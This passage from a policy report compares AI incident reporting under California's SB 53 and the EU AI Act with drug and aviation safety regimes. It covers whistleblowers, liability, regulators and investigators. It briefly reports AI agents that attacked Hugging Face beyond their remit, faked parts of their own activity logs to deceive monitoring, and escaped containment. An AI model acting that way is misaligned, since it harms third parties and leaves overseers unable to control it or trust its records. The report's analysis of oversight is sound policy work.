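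An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

Covered employees can report dangers that the company has no duty to report. The act's whistleblower protections consider catastrophic risk across all of a developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An engineer could therefore warn the Attorney General about a smaller model, even though the company would not have to report an incident involving it.

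Critics object mainly to how few people qualify for protection. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the definition of who qualifies excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and most ordinary staff. An earlier version of the bill included contractors, but the legislature removed them, according to California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Assembly committee's analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

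This criticism is fair because the person who first sees an agent misusing a package server may well work on infrastructure and have no formal safety role. California's general whistleblower statute still protects that person for reporting a violation of SB 53, but it is less likely to help someone who warns of a danger that involves no legal violation.

Luskin is only partly right that the harm threshold is too high. An employee doesn't have to wait until more than 50 people are dead or seriously hurt, because the act protects warnings of a danger. But the danger must be of that size unless the employee is reporting a violation, and proving that a risk was catastrophic would be expensive. By comparison, the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law, sets no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation.

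Luskin also finds the remedies vague. SB 53 mentions court orders and lawyers' fees but not back pay or damages, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides for whistleblowers who expose corporate fraud. Employees can still seek back pay and damages under other California laws.

European law protects more people but covers reports on fewer subjects. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to infringements of the Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. They can report inside the company or to an authority, and can go public in some cases, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. If an employer dismisses someone who reported, it has to prove that it had other reasons.

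The EU whistleblower directive protects reports of actual or likely breaches of law, so a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but lawful has a better claim to protection in California. The AI Act's research exemption adds to the problem, because a model's escape during internal testing may not breach the Act. A researcher who reported the escape would then have to rely on having had reasonable grounds to think it was a breach.

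European aviation avoids much of this by making reporting an ordinary part of the job. A mechanic who reports a fault can tell an angry manager that the law required it. Neither AI law places a reporting duty on individual employees, so reporting remains exceptional, and a manager can resent an AI engineer for choosing to go to the Attorney General.

### What a reporting duty does to blame

Courts often judge a company by what it knew, or should have known, before the harm. A report shows that the company knew of a problem by a certain date. Without a reporting duty, the evidence may be scattered through emails and chat logs, and the company can argue that it learned of the problem later.

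Suppose the company whose software ranked an emergency call too low reports on 14 March 2028 that a recent update may have misjudged callers with a strong regional accent. If another caller with that accent dies on 2 June, the company can hardly claim the death was unforeseen. The argument will be about what it did in the 80 days between the report and the death. Having withdrawn the update at once, for example, would protect it.

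A report also creates a record of what the authority knew. TWA's 1970 letter to the FAA is part of the reason the NTSB could blame the agency for failing to act before the 1974 crash. A regulator that receives reports and ignores them shares the blame, which may be one reason regulators don't always want more reports.

A reporting duty also makes failing to report wrong in itself, even when nobody seems to have been hurt, as with Roche's unassessed reports. An AI developer could therefore be at fault for hiding an accident it was not to blame for.

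Dated warnings can mislead, though, because most early warnings come to nothing, as most of EMA's potential signals did. After a disaster, people remember the one report that described the right problem and forget the hundreds of similar reports that led nowhere. A fair judgement depends on whether anyone could have told them apart at the time.

The duty to report may also encourage companies not to look for problems, since a company cannot report or ignore a warning it never received. The EU counters this for the most capable models by requiring companies to keep track of incidents. SB 53 is weaker here because developers must report the date of an incident but not the date they discovered it, so a report proves only that the developer knew by the day it filed.

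California's lawsuit against OpenAI already uses this kind of reasoning, since the state calls the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. OpenAI's own account will probably help the state argue this, because it says the agents first had internet access in May.

### Suing over a missing report

When a company's silence about a drug or medical device leads to an injury, American courts have made it difficult for the victim to sue over the silence itself, because only the federal government may enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

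In the leading case, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients who blamed their injuries on bone screws accused a consultant of deceiving the FDA to get the screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that federal law pre-empted, or overrode, their state-law claims because the claims depended on duties owed to the FDA, and policing those duties is the agency's job.

*Buckman* was about fraud on the FDA, but many courts have extended it to claims over missing reports. Claims over devices with the FDA's full approval face a further obstacle, because federal law also blocks state requirements that differ from or add to its own. A patient must therefore sue over something that federal law forbids, and the claim survives only if state law would support it even without the federal rule.

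In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court in the western United States recognised such a claim. The patient had become paralysed after receiving a Medtronic pain pump and said the company had failed to report known risks to the FDA. The court reasoned that Arizona law already required manufacturers to warn of dangers, and that reporting to the FDA could be a way of doing so. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2014 (McCarty, 2014, *SCOTUS passes on Stengel*).

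*Stengel* depended on a reading of Arizona law that the state's Supreme Court later rejected. According to Justia's *Conklin v. Medtronic, Inc*, the court held in 2018 that federal law pre-empts a claim for failing to send adverse event reports to the FDA.

Other states have reached the opposite conclusion. In *Glover v. Bausch & Lomb*, a patient blamed an artificial eye lens for her loss of vision. The federal appeals court could not tell whether Connecticut law required manufacturers to warn a regulator, so it asked the state's highest court, according to the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Glover v. Bausch & Lomb Inc*. That court found such a duty in 2022, and the federal court then revived the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bausch & Lomb Cataract Lens Eye Injury Lawsuit Gets Reinstated*.

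Bexis (2025) surveyed these rulings for lawyers who defend manufacturers. Six federal appeals courts had held at least some failure-to-report claims pre-empted. Three, including one of the six, allow such claims where state law recognises a duty to report. Bexis acknowledges omitting some decisions unfavourable to manufacturers, so the survey probably makes the law look somewhat more favourable to companies than it is. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on the question.

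Rulings in 2026 have not settled whether patients can bring failure-to-report claims under state law. In *Wieder*, a federal court in New York accepted that state law might allow such a claim in some circumstances. The claim failed because the patients said that the FDA had received "multitudes" of reports, according to Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*. In August, a Connecticut judge allowed failure-to-report claims over a birth control clip to go ahead, as Law360's *Mealey's Drugs & Devices* (2026) reported.

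The Supreme Court also decided *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a related case on pesticide labels, that year. According to Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, the Court rejected the argument that new evidence can later make an approved label unlawful. The case was about warnings to customers rather than reports to a regulator, but defence lawyers will probably cite it in disputes over both.

Even where a court allows the claim, the patient has to show that the missing report would have made a difference. In a 2020 Pennsylvania case, the court expected patients to identify events that the company had not reported and explain how reports of them would have reached their doctors in time. This is hard to show when the FDA does not have to publish the reports it receives.

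Someone injured by an AI model in California would not face the *Buckman* problem, because SB 53 is a state law. But only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties, and a private claim would need another basis in state law. Causation would be harder to prove than in the drug cases, because reports to Cal OES are confidential and would seldom have reached the victim.

A federal reporting duty could block even this kind of lawsuit. In 2018 another federal appeals court applied *Buckman* to reports owed to the FAA, so *Buckman*'s reasoning is not limited to drugs and devices. If Congress created a similar duty for AI developers and left enforcement to a federal agency, companies would argue that injured people could no longer sue over a missing report.

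## What authorities do with the reports

A report prevents further harm only if someone reads it, works out what went wrong and warns others at risk. In medicine and aviation, established bodies divide these jobs between them. The AI laws name someone to receive the reports but mostly leave the investigation to the company that filed them.

| Reports on | Who reads them | Who looks for the cause | Who gets a warning | What the public sees |
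|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs on sale, EU | EMA and national regulators | Regulators, by comparing cases | Doctors and patients, through product information | Yearly figures and the outcome of signals |
| Air accidents, US | NTSB | NTSB | FAA and industry, through recommendations | Report on the causes |
| Aviation hazards, US | NASA | Usually nobody | Whoever can fix the hazard | Selected reports, without names |
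| Frontier models, California | Cal OES | Nobody in particular | Other officials, if the state shares the report | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| Most capable models, EU | AI Office | The provider | National authorities, as appropriate | No regular summary |
| High-risk AI systems, EU | National authority | The provider | The Commission and the system's own customers | No regular summary |

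Neither AI regime requires anyone to warn other developers. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that corrects a high-risk system must tell its distributors and deployers, but it need not tell competitors that sell similar tools. United Airlines' 1974 notice likewise went only to its own pilots.

### Cal OES

Cal OES has a broad remit, with divisions that include public safety communications and the Seismic Safety Commission. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed $3 billion for it, including about $2.2 billion in federal money, and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. There seems to be no public figure for how many of its staff work on AI.

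The AI reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the Governor of California (2026) describes as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. The reporting system was not ready when SB 53 took effect, so early in 2026 Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* told companies to use the contact details on the agency's website in the meantime. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* now links to a secure portal for incident reports from developers and the public, and for large developers' summaries of risk from internal use.

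A cybersecurity centre is a sensible place to send a report about stolen model weights. It is less clearly suited to judging whether a model's deception shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, because that is a question about how AI models behave.

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. That is right for the three triggers that require harm, at least on their natural reading. It is more doubtful for the deception trigger. Snow spoke before OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their detailed accounts later that month, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is close to a textbook case of deceiving a developer's monitoring. Cal OES may have known more than the public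 did at the time, but SB 53 does not require it to look again when new facts come out.

California has not published how many reports it has received, and its first yearly summary is not due until 1 January 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

If the first yearly report shows few or no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether little happened or companies failed to report what did. Cal OES could reduce this uncertainty by stating how many reports came from developers, how many came from the public and how many it judged not to qualify.

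The Attorney General's department, which enforces the law, also requested $4.3 million for new legislative mandates including SB 53, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. About $250,000 a year would pay for consultants, so the department apparently expects to need some outside expertise.

### What California's advisers recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treated incident reports mainly as a way to get existing regulators to act on AI risks. Bommasani and colleagues argued that these regulators could address many of the risks that reports uncover, possibly without new powers over AI, and that reviewing what they can already do would show where the gaps are. For example, a report of a chatbot giving dangerous advice on drug doses could go to a health regulator.

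SB 53 follows this only in part. Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies, but it receives reports of only four extreme kinds of incident, few of which would normally fall to a health or consumer regulator.

Bommasani and colleagues also wanted the threshold for a reporting duty to fit its purpose, and mentioned the number of users as an alternative to computing power. The number of users is arguably the better measure for harms that appear after release, since a small model with 200 million users can hurt more people than a much larger one with few users. SB 53's reporting duty depends on computing power alone.

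*Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, is about how California carries out the law. Ziosi and colleagues list triage, meaning how officials sort information about incidents, among the early choices that will shape the state's handling of AI risk for years. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents and to check companies' claims independently.

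Cal OES is poorly equipped to check reports. A developer has to send only a short description and has no duty to follow up, so officials who doubt a report can only ask for more. Triage is easy while almost no reports arrive. It would take much more work if the legislature adopted the November recommendations and required a report of every loss of control, which could mean several reports each working day. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting", CalMatters reported. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Cal OES, which may help its advice get attention there.

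### The AI Office and the national authorities

The European Commission has not published a total either. It has confirmed one report from OpenAI, about the German wiki. This autumn it had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which suggests that it could not tell from the reports it already held, probably because many of the incidents were not reportable.

Authorities do share some information. According to Uuk, the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including incidents, to the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. The forum includes campaigners and companies. But a committee briefing reaches far fewer people than a drug's product information, which carries safety signals to every doctor.

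Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results. Incident reports have the same weakness because they also rely on providers' own accounts.

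Article 70 of the Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities, but many missed the deadline. The existing authorities have received almost no reports, because so few providers are bound by the reporting duties yet.

Reports will be spread across different authorities. Data protection authorities generally supervise high-risk AI in policing and border control, and financial supervisors handle much of it in banking. Only the Commission will be in a position to see all the reports, since each authority must notify it of every serious incident. The Act creates an EU database in which providers register high-risk systems, but no incident database comparable to EudraVigilance.

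Authorities in California and the EU will not easily share reports with each other either. SB 53 lets officials share them with the federal government and state agencies but does not mention foreign regulators. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with authorities in other countries once they have a confidentiality arrangement. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that AI incidents are often international, as the Hugging Face attack was. By comparison, EMA routinely passes drug reports to the World Health Organization.

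### The case for an independent investigator

METR and Redwood Research came closest to conducting an accident investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, but they worked on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reports that their work covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode AI, thought they did a good job but said their report hardly covered OpenAI's organisational failures.

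An air accident investigator would have started with those questions. Chatzipanagiotis proposes a body of independent investigators under the AI Act, separate from both the companies and the regulator, that would be entitled to ask them.

Separation from the regulator matters because the AI Office is part of the Commission and would otherwise have to judge the Commission's own decisions. The Commission published the Code of Practice, judged it adequate and uses it to assess companies. If a model caused harm after its provider had done everything in the Code, the natural question would be whether the Code's requirements were too weak. The FAA was in a similar position after the TWA crash.

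California's November recommendations would give Cal OES a role resembling an investigator's. It would have to investigate after every emergency shutdown of a model, draw lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This rule would not have led to an investigation in July, because the attack had ended a week before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, so the state would not have ordered a shutdown. Cal OES might also have to examine the consequences of a shutdown order it had advised on.

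### Objections to an investigator

One objection is that too few people could do the work, and most of them work for AI companies or depend on them. For example, since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Rif Saurous of METR, an independent tester, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reported.

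The shortage is a good reason to keep an investigative body small, but not to go without one. Such a body could pick perhaps ten incidents a year and borrow specialists for each. A legal right of access would also relieve the pressure Saurous described, because the body wouldn't need the company to invite it back. The November recommendations raise a related idea for audits, which is to have state officials assign the auditor instead of the company hiring one.

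Authorities also depend on company data, which is a harder problem. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage and flight recorders, while an AI incident leaves logs on the company's own machines. The company may overwrite those logs without meaning any harm, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt the server holding the agents' message board.

*Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways of monitoring models in use, verifying what they do and enforcing rules on them, which gives some idea of the evidence an investigator could hope for. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run. However, that figure holds only if the company operating the model cooperates, and the threats considered include a company that lies about which model it is running. An investigator might therefore first have to establish which model was involved, whereas the identity of a crashed aircraft is rarely in doubt.

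Cloud providers could supply some independent evidence. *Beyond Training* discusses a proposal for them to act as record-keepers and verifiers. Their records could show when a job ran and on how many chips, but probably not what the model did. The records would not cover developers that own their data centres, or openly available models that people run at home. A duty to preserve logs from the moment a company suspects an incident would cover more cases, and Article 73 already includes a partial version of this duty.

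The third objection is secrecy. An NTSB report is valuable mostly because every airline can read it, but the security objection to detailed incident reports applies even more strongly to a published investigation. Under the November recommendations, licensed auditors would give the state unredacted findings, which would inform the state but not other developers. An investigator could publish the causes and its recommendations, and share the technical details in confidence with developers that run similar tests. Developers would then learn about each other's weaknesses, which they may resist more strongly than disclosure to the government.

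### Keeping reports apart from liability

Chatzipanagiotis also proposes separating reporting from liability. In aviation this separation does victims fairly little harm, because international law makes airlines pay for a passenger's death up to a fixed sum without proof of fault. People harmed by AI have no comparable right to compensation. In *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) criticised *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for saying nothing substantial about liability. They point out that even the vetoed SB 1047 would have held developers liable only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

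If legislators now barred incident reports from court, victims could lose one of the few documents that show what a developer knew, and get nothing in return. A narrower rule seems better. It could keep an investigator's conclusions and interviews with staff out of lawsuits but leave the company's logs and its own reports available as evidence. Engineers could then talk freely to the investigator, although the company would still word its report with its lawyers.

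### What the public databases show about pooling

Even without an investigator, an authority might learn by analyzing many reports together, as drug regulators do. The public AI incident databases show some of the difficulties it might face.

The AI Incident Database collects accounts of AI failures from the press, academic work and official inquiries. Users submit the accounts, and volunteer or professional editors approve them. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 of the database's reports, which described 815 incidents. Counting each report as an incident would overstate the total almost fivefold. The error would also vary by type of incident, because the press publishes many articles about a dramatic accident and none about a rejected loan application.

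Editors match reports to incidents by hand, which can be difficult. In one case, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, while another put the number sent to hospital at 24, and the two articles gave different local names for the warehouse's location. A program comparing numbers and places might record two accidents where a person can see there was only one.

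Russo and colleagues built a tool that compares the wording of a new report with past incidents and ranks the most likely matches. Using the full description as well as the title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points on average, and the tool's performance improved as they trained it on more reports. An editor still makes the final decision.

Legal reporting would also create duplicates, since a system's deployer, its provider and the provider of the underlying model may all report the same death. The first recipient could issue a shared case number, which would prevent most of the confusion.

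Missing reports are harder to correct, and there seems to be no good estimate of how many AI incidents the databases miss. The gaps are not random. In July 2026, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had incidents they hadn't disclosed. Meta has since reported one. A database sorted by company that summer would have made the two most open developers look the most dangerous.

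### Whether pooled reports can reveal patterns

Drug signal detection compares shares of reports, so it can work without data on how many people took a drug. In principle, an AI authority could make the same comparison for each model, but it would first have to decide what counts as one product.

Suppose that a general-purpose model tends to confuse milligrams with micrograms, and that 24 different medical products run on it. Over a year each product causes one reported overdose. The developer updates the model every month, so two of the reports fall under each version. The usual test for a drug signal requires at least three cases:

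| Grouped by | Cases in each group | Enough for a signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | No |
| Monthly version of the model | 2 | No |
| Model, all versions together | 24 | Yes, if the ratio is also high |

Grouping reports by model lets the authority find the fault, but if the June update corrected the error, the earlier reports would still count against a model that no longer makes it. The authority therefore needs the model's name and version in every report, and SB 53 requires neither. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know which version its supplier was running on a given day.

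Shares of reports also don't reveal a model that causes twice as many harms of every kind as its competitors, because its ratio looks normal. Finding such a model requires usage figures. Suppose an authority receives 30 reports about model A, which handled 900 million conversations, and 10 about model B, which handled 100 million. Model B has fewer reports but a higher rate, with one for every 10 million conversations compared with one for every 30 million for model A.

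This gap is easier to close for AI than for drugs. European drug makers include sales volumes in their periodic safety reports, but they can only estimate how many patients took the medicine. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count every request, though neither AI law requires it to include that count in an incident report. Nobody has this count for models with openly available weights.

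Even with perfect reports, small numbers would remain a problem, because the few serious AI incidents that must be reported would be spread across many models and kinds of harm.

Investigators can often reproduce an AI failure, whereas nobody can give the same patient the same drug 10,000 times. After a single report, a tester with the original input and the right version of the model can repeat the request 10,000 times, then do the same with the previous version. If the new version confuses the units 30 times and the old one twice, that is strong evidence that the update introduced the fault.

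The method works only if the company has kept both the input and the old version. It works much less well for agents, because their behaviour depends on what they encounter. The attack on Hugging Face relied partly on credentials that were exposed on the internet in July, so a rerun in September would have gone differently.
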